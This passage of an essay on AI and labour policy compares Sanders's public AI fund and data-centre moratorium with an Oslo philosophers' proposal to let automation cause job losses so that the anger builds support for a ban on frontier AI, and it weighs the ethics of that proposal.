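Sanders wants to slow AI as well as share it. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop the development of new AI infrastructure, as 杨 reports. He has also called for a moratorium on data centres until worker protections are in place, though he said in June that he is "not a Luddite".

Sharing the gains from automation can conflict with slowing it down. The public fund would grow with the AI companies, so each data centre that Congress blocked could reduce everyone's dividend. A government that relied on the money might prefer fast automation. Most workers would not, at least with payments this small, because someone who loses a $60,000 salary and gains $1,000 is much worse off. The two aims are compatible if the delay gives the public time to acquire its share before workers lose their leverage.

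Other measures slow automation in particular jobs. In *AI Won’t Create a Permanent Underclass. Socialism Will*, which argues for redistribution without socialism, bturtel reports that Rhode Island now requires shops to keep one staffed checkout lane for every three self-checkout stations. Such a rule saves cashiers' jobs for a while, but the employer still owns the machines and has good reason to lobby for repeal.

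Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo want to go much further than Sanders and stop advanced AI altogether, at least for a time. Their main concern is that AI could destroy humanity. Their paper, *Automation and Its Discontents*, starts from a proposal by three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, to use AI accidents as warnings that could win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a serious warning may never come, and that allowing accidents for political gain is hard to justify. They would use anger over lost jobs instead.

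Their plan only works if jobs disappear quickly. Millions of people who lost their jobs at the same time would see a common cause, and many would doubt that retraining was worthwhile if AI would soon take their next job too. Unions and threatened small businesses could then demand an international ban on frontier AI research. If jobs disappear gradually, governments can make small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. The American labour market of 2026, with weak hiring and few layoffs, looks more like the gradual case.

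Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income, because "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". Sanders's fund combines two of the policies they list as likely to soften that pain. A $1,000 payment probably wouldn't pacify anyone who had lost a career, but a generous basic income might.

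Sterri and Skjelbred raise serious objections to their own plan. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, increase tension between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Dangerous systems might also arrive before the backlash, although the two reply that investors will want to see products making money first. On the ethics, they argue that society usually lets companies replace workers because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. That defence fits their plan badly, because a successful ban would cut off many of the long-run benefits that are supposed to justify the harm.

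The plan also has a practical problem. Some activists would have to encourage automation while others organised its victims. The authors admit that the plan could fail if the public found out about it, but they have made it public themselves by describing it in a journal.

A ban would deal with the loss of bargaining power more directly than a public fund, because employers would still need workers, though existing capitalists would keep their property. Timing is again a problem, because Sterri and Skjelbred would wait until job losses were severe or widely expected, and people who have already lost their jobs can march and vote but can't strike. The movement would need the support of workers whom AI had not yet replaced, such as electricians, dockers and data centre builders.

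Philosophy Bear's distinction between technology and capitalism fits Sanders's fund better than the Oslo plan. The fund would let AI develop while changing who owns it, and the commission's veto leaves room for caution about AGI. The Oslo plan would deliberately hurry companies to replace workers under the present owners, which would accelerate capitalism, something Philosophy Bear distinguishes from technological progress. Still, their concern about AGI is a reason to want some limit on the most advanced systems, and a consequentialist couldn't reject the Oslo plan simply because it uses harm as a means. A consequentialist would have to weigh certain harm to millions of workers against an uncertain chance of a ban.
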